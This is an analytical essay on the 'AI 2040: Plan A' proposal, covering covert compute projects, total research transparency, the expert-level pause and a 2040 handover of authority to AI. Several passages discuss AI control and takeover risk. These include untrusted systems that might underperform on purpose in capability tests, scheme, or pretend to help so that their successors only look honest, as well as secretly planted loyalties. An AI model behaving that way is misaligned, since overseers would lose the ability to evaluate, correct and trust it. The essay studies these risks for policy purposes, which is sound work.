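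The treaty may also collapse before then. One author has put the chance that it dissolves or badly weakens before 2040 at about 50 percent, and the chance that a hidden project reaches top-expert-level AI undetected by then at about 10 percent. If the treaty holds, governments on good terms could extend it past 2040, but a hidden project would keep advancing during the extension.

### What the authors put into the estimate

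In its supplement "Covert AI Projects", the AI Futures Project combines a model of secret sites with its general model of AI progress to estimate how far a hidden project could get.

The number of hidden chips matters most. In the branch of the story where China cheats, its project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, according to the AI Futures Project. The whole world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development. The project therefore has 0.25 percent of the world's chips, well below the 1 percent that inspectors fail to find, presumably because the missing chips have many owners. Its 500,000 chips would match Alexander's 1.5 percent if China owned about 33 million, a sixth of the world total.

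In the model, human and AI researchers both contribute to research effort, but the speed of research depends almost entirely on the compute available for experiments. Hiring more people would therefore speed up the project only slightly, and it would increase the risk of a leak.

The project's progress also depends on the algorithms it can learn from published research and on any models it steals or copies. *AI 2040: Plan A* assumes that the project could not easily use the legally available expert-level systems for its own research, because the deal's monitors would watch how customers used them.

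The authors use these inputs to estimate when the project would reach each milestone and how likely it is to stay hidden. In the Chinese branch, it would reach top-expert-level AI in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. Larsen wrote that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects while they worked on the scenario, and that they remain very uncertain. He thought further work could significantly improve the analysis.

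### From fewer chips to slower progress

The team's best guess is that a project with a tenth of the compute would go through an intelligence explosion six times more slowly, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Larsen calls this estimate central to judging any attempt to slow AI by limiting chips.

Cutting a company's compute slows its progress by less than the size of the cut, because its algorithms keep improving. If a company loses nine-tenths of the compute it uses for experiments, AI researchers and training runs, its progress at first falls tenfold. Progress then recovers as better algorithms make later training more productive, but only partly, because better algorithms are also harder to improve on. By the time the company's AI reaches a given level of ability, its algorithms are about 1.7 times as efficient as they would have been at that level without the cut.

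Two quantities determine the size of the slowdown, N. One is k, the factor by which the cut reduces research effort. The other is β, which measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find:

N = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

The authors' interviews and surveys suggested that ten times more compute for experiments raises research effort about 2.5 times, so k is about 2.5. If β is 2, a value chosen for illustration, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms makes the next improvement four times harder, and N is the cube root of 250, or about 6.3. N would be only 2.5 if improvements never got harder, and would approach 10 if they got harder extremely fast.

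A project with 1 percent of the compute has had its compute cut tenfold twice. If each cut makes it 6 times slower, the simplest estimate is that it would be 36 times slower overall, with a range of 12 to 64. In the scenario's race, getting from the automated coder to superintelligence takes about a year, so the hidden project would need about 36 years. That is far longer than the AI Futures Project's own estimate.

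This extrapolation is crude because it assumes that research effort responds to compute in the same way at every scale, which may not hold even across a single tenfold cut. The larger problem is that one percent is a share of the world's compute, while the company that wins the race in a year has only part of that compute. One of the authors has said that a hidden project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. The table applies the same rule to several comparisons. Because the race takes about a year, each slowdown is also roughly the number of years the hidden project would take.

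| Comparison | Times less compute | Times slower | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' basic estimate | 10 | 6 | 3.5–8 |
| A hidden project against a leading company before the deal | 30 | 14 | 6–22 |
| 1 percent of the world's compute against all of it | 100 | 36 | 12–64 |
| 500,000 chips against all the compute used for AI research in early 2029 | 200 | 62 | 18–120 |

The comparison with a leading company gives the most sensible answer, 14 years. Counted from early 2030, that leads to 2044, the date in the story. The close match is partly luck, because the rule leaves out the help a hidden project would get from published research and the damage from chips wearing out.

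The deadline of a decade or more holds only if the missing chips are scattered among owners who don't work together. If 500,000 chips are a thirtieth of what a leading company had, that company had about 15 million. A single project that gathered the whole missing 1 percent, about 2 million chips, would be only 7.5 times smaller than that company and might need about five years.

### Why one year of racing becomes more than ten

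A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement was baffled that a hidden project in the Chinese branch would need "10+ years to do 1 year of work". The deal pauses training about a year before a race would have produced superintelligence. The reader found the delay especially odd because companies would keep publishing their algorithms and expert-level AI would be in ordinary use by the mid-2030s, which seemed to leave the project little work to do.

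The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the hidden project would have far less of it. The final stretch of a race takes only a year because companies use so much compute. A leading company with 15 million chips uses 15 million chip-years of compute in that year, which would take a hidden project with 500,000 chips 30 years. Better algorithms would let it finish in about half that time.

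Published research would help a hidden project, but the Consortium tries to make AI better mainly through larger training runs, an approach that is no use to anyone without the chips. Some things are also hard to pass on in a paper, such as methods that work only at large scale, software built around particular hardware, and huge collections of training tasks. Customers who use an expert-level system don't get its weights either.

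This answers the puzzle about the early 2030s fairly well but is less convincing for later years. By 2035 dozens of companies will have spent five years publishing their methods, and vast numbers of expert-level systems will then start work on alignment. The AI Futures Project concedes that it is probably impossible to solve alignment without making some progress on algorithms. A hidden project would benefit from that work too.

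### A method that needs few chips

Some critics expect researchers to find a way to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make this calculation irrelevant. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the people who matter most are those experimenting with small models and publishing the results. Once they find the new approach, he expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train superintelligence from scratch.

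One author replied that sudden improvements of this kind, which work with much less compute than the leading companies use, have been rare. People have long been thinking about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. The author would worry more if there were reason to expect much more effort on the search under Plan A, but said that advances in neuroscience might make the search easier.

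Ordinary improvements are too small to have this effect quickly. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measures them by compute-equivalent gain, where a gain of 2 means a company gets the same result with half the compute. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that leading companies frequently find gains of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and every once in a while about 10. Getting from 15 million chips to 1,000 would take a gain of 15,000, which is more than four gains of 10 multiplied together. Many of the gains may also require large scale, in which case a small project could not use them.

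However, the critics are predicting a different kind of AI, which past improvements to the present kind can't rule out. Plan A also contains the reason for concern that the author was looking for. From 2035, billions of expert-level systems would work on alignment. In the best case that Alexander describes on Astral Codex Ten, they would replace today's AI with a more mathematical kind that people could prove safe. A search for a new kind of AI could easily find one that needs far fewer chips. The historical rate of such discoveries is therefore reasonable evidence for the first years of the deal but weak evidence for the last five.

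Keeping the research secret would solve only part of this problem. One critic of the plan proposed security clearances for AI researchers, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another reader of the announcement pointed out that both governments would then know about an efficient method, and either could run it without the other noticing. The critic agreed that this would be very bad, and put the chance of extinction within three years at 95 percent even if only the two governments had the method. The critic wanted secrecy mainly because it would delay the discovery.

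### Stolen and copied models

A project would catch up much faster by stealing a model's weights, because it would not have to train the model. In the Chinese branch, the project takes about a year to get from top-expert-level AI to superintelligence. In the race the same step takes two months, and 14 times that is a little over two years. If the project stole an expert-level model in 2035, when the legal companies are due to reach that level, it might therefore have superintelligence in 2036 or 2037 instead of 2044. It could take somewhat longer, because models that get their ability from huge training runs may need a lot of compute to run, and the project would have only 500,000 chips.

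Plan A therefore depends on guarding the weights at least as much as on finding the chips. According to Larsen, the scenario assumes that the Consortium quickly becomes confident in its security and restarts training in January 2030. He says the date is not essential, since countries could stay paused until they were confident. But they have to agree eventually on whether theft is possible. If they argued about security for five years, a hidden project would spend those years catching up with models that were not improving.

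Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, would probably give a hidden project less than theft would. But it is harder to prevent than theft, because the legal models have to answer customers all over the world. The plan would defend against it by monitoring use and making models refuse requests in high-risk fields. Larsen asks for better ways to limit how much ability a project could gain through distillation. One reader complained that the plan gives precise confidence levels for its count of compute but none for how often people could get around a model's refusals. Until somebody measures that, the AI Futures Project can't say how much distillation would shorten the hidden project's fourteen years.

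### What would move the deadline

Most of the uncertainty in the sixfold estimate comes from not knowing how fast algorithms are improving now, so measuring that rate better would narrow the estimate most. At the low end of the interval, a project with 30 times less compute than a leading company would need about six years and could have superintelligence in 2036, soon after the second pause begins. At the high end, it would need about 22 years, and the Consortium could wait until about 2050.

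Chip wear could also lengthen the deadline. One critic believes that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use. If so, a 14-year project would have to replace its hardware at least twice while inspectors were watching the factories. The estimate would then depend more on how well inspectors controlled new chips than on how many a country had hidden in 2029.

If other countries found the project and were willing to shut it down, the problem would end. The AI Futures Project says that by 2040 in the scenario, lie detectors and better monitoring have made everyone very confident that no hidden project exists. When another reader asked whether the plan needs the lie detectors, one of the authors said they were not particularly important to whether Plan A is a good idea, and gave them about a two-thirds chance of working by 2040. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because without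 lie detectors the Consortium would reach 2040 less certain that nobody was about to overtake it. The group thinks a project of that size would very likely be discovered even without lie detectors, though it is less sure of this.

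## Restarting AI research in public

In the scenario, companies resume training new models in January 2030, on condition that almost everything they learn becomes public. The AI Futures Project calls this rule total research transparency. Companies may no longer keep their algorithms, code or experiments secret, but nobody may publish a frontier model's weights or take them off guarded sites. Kokotajlo presented the rule to Rodriguez and Cox as an alternative to AI projects keeping secrets for competitive reasons.

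A supplement to the plan, *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, compares four arrangements. Each would protect model weights from foreign spies, let the public use the best available AI, and allow the United States and China to check each other's use of compute without relying on trust.

| Arrangement | How it works | Share of new algorithms that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost all research is public immediately | 67% |
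| Filtered transparency | Researchers work inside a guarded site, and the public sees only reports that both governments have approved | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors stay on the site and may not send information out | 14% |
| Shutdown | Governments ban AI research that needs a lot of compute | None, because there would be no new algorithms |

The percentages are very rough guesses, and the authors say they are not security experts. Filtered transparency would leak nearly half of the algorithms because researchers would come and go and could memorise a good algorithm. A site that nobody could leave would keep most of its secrets, but everyone else would have to trust the auditors shut inside it. Plan A recommends full publicity because its authors worry more about bad regulation than about hidden projects, which would benefit from the leaks.

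### How a company would train a model

Companies would still own and run their data centres. Several companies' research data centres would share a campus, where American and Chinese auditors would make sure that each one logged its activity. Separate inference data centres would run approved models for customers and do no training.

A company's researchers would send their code and experiments to the campus, where the system would sort the records into two databases. The weights, some training data and some settings would go into a sealed database that no person, including the company's own staff, could read. The rest, including code, prompts and the AI's written reasoning, would go into a second database from which anyone could request material. A free public database would keep a copy of everything that left the campus.

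Outsiders could also buy time on the research chips and get the same access as the company's researchers. A university could run experiments on a half-trained model, for example, or a competitor could pay an AI to search the logs and write a report. After training, the weights would move to the inference data centres, which would release only the model's answers.

The plan would limit the data leaving a research data centre to about a megabyte a second and allocate that capacity by auction. A megabyte holds roughly the text of a long novel, so the limit leaves plenty of room for papers and code, but it would not be enough to protect the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, could be copied out in a million seconds, or less than 12 days. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that stealing weights over the network would take decades. For a model that size, this would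 be true only if the thief were restricted to a small part of the connection. If the weights were hidden in a thousandth of the traffic, for example, the theft would take about 32 years. The protection therefore depends on somebody noticing hidden data in the public copy.

### Customers' privacy

Customers' conversations would stay out of the public record, but the authorities could keep many of them. Data centres would log the work of any AI that helped to build robots or chips, or did research relevant to engineered pandemics. Ordinary uses such as chatbots, medicine and law could run with "zero data retention", in which the provider keeps no record. However, full protection would apply only to models behind the frontier. Guards would physically carry the high-risk logs, and some ordinary ones, to the research campuses for safety researchers to study.

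Very little computing would be fully private. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan would allow 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to run with guaranteed zero retention, 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee and 100 billion with none. If all of this were used, the first group would be about one chip in a million. The essay adds that nothing would force governments to keep even this promise of privacy, whereas the threat of losing their data centres would hold them to the rest of the deal.

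An author from the AI Futures Project replied that surveillance would be worse under a race, sabotage or a short slowdown, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI. He also said that Plan A would still work with a much larger share of private inference. If so, raising the limits on private inference could answer part of the objection.

### Why the authors want publicity

Plan A argues for publishing research mainly because governments will have to make difficult technical decisions, such as which abilities are too dangerous and which new designs to ban. If research stays secret, the only experts with up-to-date knowledge will work for the companies that officials are trying to regulate. Publication would let academics, competitors and anyone else check what those companies tell the government.

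In one example from the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning while it works. Researchers around the world notice quickly and start arguing about it. The technique could be very valuable, but safety cases depend on studying a model before its release, and a model that keeps learning could pick up new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the technique is fine, while American regulators want a ban. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, make threats and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. If the research had been secret, the Americans might not have known about it.

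Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, supports the idea in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. She had just helped run a months-long review of the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to explain in advance how each fact it wanted to publish related to misalignment. It could ask whether models reasoned in "neuralese", a form that people can't read, and all four companies said they did not use such designs. But it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

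Cotra's experience is good evidence that secrecy makes outside review slow and narrow, but weaker evidence for publishing everything, because broader private access would have solved many of her problems. Her argument about enforcement supports publishing everything more strongly. Several companies say they avoid putting "too much training pressure" on their models' written reasoning, a promise too vague for an ordinary inspector to enforce. If the training were public, competitors' researchers could see when a company broke the spirit of the promise and say so.

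Doing research in public should also make it harder to give an AI a secret loyalty, such as a hidden tendency to favour its maker or a government. Plan A claims that total research transparency "basically kills this threat", because every training step would leave a record. That claim is too strong, because training data would be a natural place to plant a loyalty and some of it would stay sealed.

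If dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, as the AI Futures Project expects, customers who dislike one company's AI can switch to another of similar quality. People whose government uses AI for propaganda may be able to use a foreign model.

Companies would also have less reason to develop dangerous methods. Many researchers would regret moving to neuralese, which would leave them unable to read an AI's reasoning, but a company may work on it anyway for fear that a competitor will develop it first. Under total research transparency, the company would see any serious attempt by a competitor and would have to share any advantage it gained. If only government auditors could see the research, the company could keep its advantage private and would have a motive to persuade the auditors that neuralese was safe.

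### Why the weights stay closed

Plan A would let people see how a company made its model but not take a copy. Companies that call their AI open usually do the reverse. DeepSeek and Meta release model weights, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* calls both companies quite opaque. A critic quoted in Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* calls this practice "open distribution", because people can run the model but can't see how the company made it.

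Plan A opposes releasing frontier weights because doing so would greatly speed up hidden projects and make misuse easier, since anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. It says that a leak would not necessarily be fatal, but that protecting the weights will probably be essential once AI matches the top human experts.

In a letter on open-weight models, Microsoft (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but it opposes a ban. It argues that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Plan A would address many of these concerns, because defenders could pay to use frontier models, outsiders could test them, and there would be dozens of suppliers. It would not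 help hospitals or dissidents who needed to run a frontier model on their own machines.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a model's demonstrated safety determines how openly its developer may release it. Plan A's authors could probably accept something similar, since one of them told the critical essay's writer that the plan would still work without the ban on open weights.

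A ban could not recall the weights companies have already released. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander estimates that the best open-weight model is about six months behind the closed frontier, and has been for several years. If that gap held until the deal began in 2029, people all over the world would have copies of models nearly as good as the best. One critic of total research transparency worried that newly published techniques could then make those models dangerous. This objection is serious because guards and upload limits would not affect copies people already had.

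### More chips instead of better algorithms

Companies can improve AI by training it with more compute or by finding better algorithms. The Consortium favours using more compute because governments can switch it off, whereas they can't recall algorithms.

Suppose companies want a hundredfold improvement, measured as the increase in compute multiplied by the increase in algorithmic efficiency. If they used 50 times the compute and algorithms twice as efficient, a hidden project that read their papers would become at most twice as efficient. If they used twice the compute and algorithms 50 times as efficient, the hidden project could become up to 50 times as efficient. The split would also matter if the deal collapsed and governments destroyed the extra chips, because that would remove the gains from compute but not those from algorithms.

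Companies have so far relied on both, so regulators would have to hold back a source of progress that is much harder to measure than compute.

### Whether publication would slow research

The AI Futures Project expects publication to discourage research on algorithms, because a company that had to share its discoveries would have less reason to pay for them. When a reader of its announcement warned that people tend to underinvest in anything that becomes a public good, one of the authors replied that this was "a feature, not a bug".

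The reader also suspected that companies would look for advances their competitors couldn't use, such as methods that depend on private data or special hardware. That would partly suit the plan, since hidden projects would struggle to use those advances too. But smaller companies would also struggle, so fewer of them would catch up.

Other critics think publication could speed up progress. One pointed out that Google published the transformer, the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their success, and argued that most technical progress comes from people sharing their ideas. Another thought Plan A leaves out the advantage of being first, since a company that had to publish a method immediately could still have a better product on sale while its competitors were learning to use the method.

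Nevin Freeman, host of the podcast Buying Into the Singularity, argued to Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, that researchers like to publish and that DeepMind and early OpenAI had to let them do so to recruit them. Total research transparency, he said, would offer researchers both academic prestige and a technology company's budget. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Dean found this compelling and agreed that "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulation.

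Publishing research may improve oversight and help other companies catch up, but the plan can't count on it to slow research. If regulators failed to limit research on algorithms, publication would spread the results faster.

Publishing research also conflicts with the plan's principle of reversibility. A reader observed that total research transparency is to some extent the opposite of protecting computers against hackers, and that governments could not undo it. They could stop publishing new research, but everyone would keep the old. The best defence is that much of the research would leak anyway. Plan A estimates that full publicity leaks 20 percentage points more than filtered transparency, but 53 points more than a site that nobody may leave.

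Some critics want penalties for sharing research. One of the authors replied that such restrictions would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks and safety cases, but he was open to them if the political will appeared and governments could limit the harm.

### Whether regulators could keep up

In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, the critic who imagined an Indian company making its AI smoother to use gave the story a discouraging ending. In the story, the company uses a new training dataset, which India's lenient regulator has apparently approved. The academics complain to an American agency that has only 200 staff, because it can't easily more than double in size each year. Fifty of those staff joined to stop an ocean data centre from harming fish. By the time the agency's talks with India make progress, European companies and two American ones have probably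 copied the method.

A month later, tests suggest that the new technique may be making AI more inclined to scheme. The agency takes another month to reach the president, who is busy with a war and other business. To stop the technique's use, the president would have to confront other world leaders over an ambiguous test score. The critic concludes that regulators could at most halve the speed of algorithmic progress this way, and would prefer that they control chips and factories.

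The story understates the plan's transparency. Under total research transparency, the public would see logs checked by American and Chinese auditors, so a company could not hide its method by writing a vague paper. But the plan lets companies keep some datasets sealed, and the Indian company's improvement comes from a dataset, so the company might still be able to keep it secret.

Publicity would not solve the rest of the problem. Everyone in the story can see that something has changed, but the regulators are too slow and distracted to deal with it. The authors argue that officials could draw on a huge amount of outside analysis, but accept that the government would still have to make good decisions. The critic agrees that AI assistants would help, but doubts they would fix the dysfunction. Continual learning is an easier case because it is a conspicuous breakthrough with an obvious danger.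 Regulators would find it much harder to stop many small improvements that each looked harmless.

AI 2040 also admits that publicity could encourage "safety theater", because companies might avoid research that could embarrass them. For example, a company that had to publish every bad result from testing its models for misbehaviour might choose not to look for misbehaviour. Under filtered transparency, only auditors and other companies would see those results.

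### How much companies disclose now

AI companies disclose far less than Plan A would require. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored developers out of 100, and the average fell from 58 to 40 in a year. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their training compute and how people used their models. Part of the fall may be because the index added new questions and companies.

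Cotra calls total research transparency "a very tall order", and Plan A predicts that the leading companies and much of the American executive branch will oppose it. Some people inside the companies like the idea. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, says he loves the plan's push for transparency and diffusion, though he doesn't agree with the whole plan.

Cotra expects the world will probably have to settle for outside auditors, and she particularly wants more of them to work inside the companies. In METR's first exercise of this kind, one employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses from the inside and could not tell even his manager how it was going. In METR's wider review, companies could redact anything they had told it.

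This kind of auditing is most like filtered transparency, but without the Chinese auditors. Cotra thinks it can help a lot, though she warns that anything less than total research transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust powerful AI. Auditors inside a company might be able to ask the open-ended questions that METR could not. But competitors and universities still couldn't check the auditors' conclusions against the training records, and smaller companies couldn't use those records to catch up.

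## Raising AI to expert level, pausing, and handing over in 2040

Public research would let governments see what companies are building, but governments would still have to decide how capable to let AI become. In the scenario, they set a shared ceiling on its abilities. Training restarts in January 2030, and the governments raise the ceiling until AI reaches top-expert level in 2035, then hold it there. Alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI systems in 2039, and authority starts to pass to those systems in 2040.

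In the race branch, AI goes from top-expert level to superintelligence in about two months. Under Plan A, it would stay at top-expert level for about five years, thirty times as long.

### How governments would decide to raise the ceiling

Plan A would have the United States and China raise the ceiling at the same time and rate, to remove the usual excuse for taking risks. Planned Obsolescence says that under the deal, each country could gain confidence in its own systems without worrying that the other would cut corners and race ahead.

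Each country would regulate its own companies and judge their safety cases, with no world regulator. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, regulators could read one another's rules and the research behind them, and negotiate until the rules matched. The post estimates that total research transparency would give the wider world about 90 percent of the information that matters for safety decisions, compared with 40 percent if only selected auditors could report on the research.

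According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, companies could research new algorithms as long as they published them, and the Consortium would then decide which were too dangerous to use. This creates a weakness, because everyone would know how the banned algorithms worked, so a country that broke the deal could adopt all of them almost at once.

Until 2040, safety would depend mainly on containing and monitoring the AI systems. A safety case for a higher ceiling would therefore have to show that the next systems could not cause a catastrophe even if their goals were bad, and regulators would have to be highly confident of this before agreeing. This is easier to judge than whether the systems' goals are good, because it depends mostly on what the systems can do. Tests of their abilities could still be wrong, since a system might underperform on purpose.

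If the evidence was bad, the ceiling would stay where it was. A company might have to repeat a training run with a different design, or accept a "safety tax", the extra cost of getting the same ability from a safer method. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo compared this to the price of seat belts and airbags. For example, governments could ban AI that reasons in a form people can't read, and companies could use more chips to get the same ability from a readable design. In a race, a company that accepted the tax alone would fall behind.

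Regulators could also disagree about the evidence, as they do in the scenario's 2031 dispute over continual learning. Both governments must agree on a shared ceiling, so the more cautious one can control how fast it rises, but only while it is willing to keep arguing with the other.

The quality of these decisions may matter more than the length of the slowdown. *Five counterintuitive insights* puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent if governments carry out a ten-year Plan A well. It gives 50 percent for a ten-year slowdown enforced only by harsh limits on compute, with no exception for safety research, and 20 percent for a race. On these figures, managing the slowdown well adds 45 points, more than the 30 gained by replacing a race with a crude slowdown. Lifland's estimate for Plan A is much lower, at 42 percent, but it also covers cases where governments carry out the plan badly.

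### Why the pause comes at expert level

Alexander gives two reasons on Astral Codex Ten for stopping at top-expert-level AI. It would be similar enough to today's AI that current alignment methods might mostly work on it. If they didn't, guarded data centres could still contain it, but he does not think they could contain a superintelligence.

The plan's alignment roadmap, by Greenblatt and Larsen, gives a more precise version of this reasoning. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a reader's summary, describes two thresholds:

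- **Min-H** is the lowest level of general ability at which AI could take over the management of AI development, provided it was also aligned. It would at least have to be able to automate both AI research and technical safety research.
- **Max-C** is the highest level at which people can still control AI without spending so much on control that the AI is no longer worth using.

The roadmap would normally pause at Min-H. Pausing earlier would give researchers less help and weaker systems to study. Going further would be more dangerous and might bring little benefit, because Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to limit progress by then. People would have to check the smarter systems' work before letting them continue.

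The reasoning depends on AI becoming useful enough before it becomes too dangerous to control, and nobody knows whether it will. If AI would become too dangerous first, the roadmap accepts some risk and continues to Min-H, but it was written for Plan C, in which the leading company is only 1 to 12 months ahead. The roadmap calls itself a very rough draft and says that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely result of following it. Under Plan A, governments would have years to spare, so they could stop at a lower level and accept slower research.

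A ceiling would also be hard to define for AI with uneven abilities. If AI was much worse at conceptual work than at coding, it could already be speeding up ordinary AI research enormously by the time it reached Min-H. If regulators waited until it matched the best philosophers, it would already be far better at coding than the best programmers.

### What the AI systems would do during the pause

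Many of the expert-level systems would run the economy, cure diseases and advise governments. Billions of others would work on alignment, although at first nobody would know whether they could be trusted.

Alexander expects AI to become less aligned gradually as it becomes more capable. He expects it to pursue goals more independently, scheme more coherently, have more options that its training never covered, and draw stranger lessons from that training. At the level of top experts, AI would have undergone only part of this change, so it might still do useful work even if its goals were somewhat wrong.

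According to Kokotajlo, researchers would first use that work to build expert-level systems that were honest and cooperative, though not guaranteed to be so in every situation. Vast numbers of these improved systems, possibly thinking much faster than people, would then do alignment research. Their final task would be to develop AI that people could thoroughly understand or prove safe.

The most dangerous step would be moving from the untrusted systems to the improved ones. If the first systems only pretended to help, people could approve successors that only looked honest, and billions of copies would then build on the mistake. More time and chips would not correct the mistake unless somebody noticed it.

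Companies would have little commercial reason to pay for safety research, because they would have to publish results that their competitors could use. *Five counterintuitive insights* suggests large government subsidies, as well as temporary patents that would let a company with a new safety method deploy more capable models than its competitors. Subsidies seem safer, since they would fund the research without letting anyone deploy more capable models.

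People would also have to decide what the aligned systems should value. An AI could obey its government, follow the general will of humanity or search for moral truths on its own. Alexander thinks each country would probably choose values for its own systems, or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and the systems would then bargain over any conflicts.

Some readers of the plan would prefer coherent extrapolated volition, an old proposal that AI should do what people would want if they had thought for much longer. One reader replied that after a thousand years of thought, a person might want things their present self finds alien, and that many people would not agree in advance to be bound by those wants. A possible compromise is for AI to act only where many simulated future versions of the same person agree. Researchers can work on such proposals during the pause, but experiments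 can't settle whether a person ought to accept their future self's judgement.

### What the extra research could buy

By Lifland's estimates, Plan A would increase the compute for safety research far more than the human work.

| | Race | Plan A | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, in H100-equivalent-years | 500,000 | 100 billion | 200,000 times |
| Human work, in researcher-years | 200 | 1 million | 5,000 times |
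| Compute for each researcher-year | 2,500 | 100,000 | 40 times |

A leading company with 15 million chips would use up the race's compute allowance in 12 days. Using Plan A's allowance over five years would take 20 billion chips, about 70 times as many as the world has in the scenario in 2029. The increase in compute therefore depends on building many more chips as well as on the extra time. The human work would occupy 200,000 people for the same five years.

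With these resources, researchers could pursue thousands of approaches at once, repeat one another's experiments and abandon work that failed. They could also study the kind of AI they needed to align. *Five counterintuitive insights* points out that a long pause before the invention of the transformer might have produced safety research that nobody could use afterwards.

Extra resources would help less with ideas that have to come one after another. The post's author thinks alignment might need hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed. AI that thought a hundred times faster than people would fit about 500 years of thinking into a five-year pause, towards the low end of that range. In a race, the two months between top-expert level and superintelligence would allow about 17 years of thinking at the same speed.

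More researchers also don't guarantee cumulative progress. Richard Ngo gives the example of psychology, which has many brilliant, hard-working people who passed difficult exams, but whose results he thinks have failed to add up to a robust understanding of the mind. The same could happen with billions of AI researchers, especially on questions where nobody can easily check the answer. Supervision would also be harder for people, because there would be 40 times as much computing per researcher-year of human work as in a race.

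Lifland estimates takeover risk at 75 percent in a race and 28 percent under Plan A, which suggests low returns from adding compute. Even if compute alone caused that whole fall, each tenfold increase would remove only roughly a sixth of the remaining risk, so another tenfold increase would reduce the 28 percent to about 23. Once a project has this many chips, better judgement about what to study and which results to believe is probably worth more than additional hardware.

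### What governments would hand over

Politicians would keep their jobs after the handover. Alexander divides government into a policy layer, which people would continue to run, and a sovereignty layer, which would pass to AI once people were very certain that it was fully aligned. The American president and the leader of China would still make day-to-day decisions, but if one of them tried to stage a coup or launch nuclear weapons for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse.

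Alexander argues that AI should have this power because most of the remaining dangers would come from people. A government could cheat on the deal, abandon it or start a nuclear war. He thinks that if AI really was aligned by then, it would be safer to give it the final say over the means of doing these things.

The roadmap uses "handoff" differently, to mean that AI does virtually all the work of developing its successors, manages outside risks and makes the strategic decisions. Governments would lose more this way than by giving up control of the missiles, because how AI developed would affect almost every other policy.

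Even the narrower handover would change who held ultimate power, because a system that could refuse a president's order to use force could also refuse an order to give its authority back. Alexander writes that aligned AI would "continue to let humans run the policy layer". People would govern with the AI's permission, and they would depend on its alignment to keep that permission.

A handover would require a different kind of evidence from raising the ceiling, because regulators could no longer rely on being able to stop a system with bad goals. The question in the roadmap is whether the systems are in a "basin of good deference", meaning that they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make each generation of successors better on all three counts. Small flaws should shrink over time if the systems are in this basin, but could otherwise grow after people had lost the power to correct them.

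Greenblatt and Larsen are unsure exactly what kind of alignment to aim for, but their best guess is corrigibility, which means AI generally follows human instructions given through the proper channels and doesn't resist people who try to oversee or change it. This is hard to reconcile with Alexander's example, in which the AI disobeys the head of state. Governments would have to decide beforehand which orders count as legitimate and what should happen when a president, a legislature and a court disagree.

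Superintelligence would not have to follow immediately. Alexander says that aligning it is harder than aligning the systems people would trust in 2040, and that if those systems needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long. In the roadmap's Plan C, the trusted systems would still have to stay ahead of competitors or stop them. Plan A would remove most of that pressure as long as the deal held.

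### Whether people would still have a real choice

By 2036 or 2037 in the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and voters, politicians and journalists all take advice from AI forecasters. By the time people decided on the handover, they would have depended for years on the same kind of systems that would receive the authority. Even in a free vote, few voters would be able to judge the question without help.

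Ngo wants a far slower handover for a related reason. He thinks most people could not understand the change and consent to it in the two years between alignment becoming a science and authority starting to pass to AI. He also worries that a coordinated handover implies that international regulators would run it, instead of the citizens of each country deciding how much influence AI should have there. AI may do 500 years' worth of thinking during the five-year pause, but Kokotajlo himself expects people's slow thinking to limit how fast society changes.

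The plan's best protection is competition. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that there would be many similar AI products, whose contents would be as open to inspection as the ingredients of packaged food, so a company could not quietly use its AI to sway an election. Voters could ask several rival systems about the handover. Comparing the answers would work well against a bias that one company had added, but poorly against a fault that all the systems shared. Shared faults are plausible because dozens of companies would be learning from the same published methods.

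Refusing to decide might not preserve human control either. Greenblatt and Larsen predict that companies left to themselves would make AI too capable too quickly, but keep people formally in charge even after they had become too slow to follow events. They consider a planned handover safer than either this drift or a gradual shift of responsibility. Their argument is strongest in a race, where people have only months. Under Plan A, governments could hand over one limited responsibility, watch the results for several years and take it back if necessary, so Ngo's slower version looks better.

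### Whether officials would act on warnings

*What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls the plan the strongest proposal yet for slowing the AI race, but argues that the plan's weakest link is the conduct of the people in charge, not the technology. It warns that they could explain away evidence of danger, and suggests holding them to a standard of behaviour.

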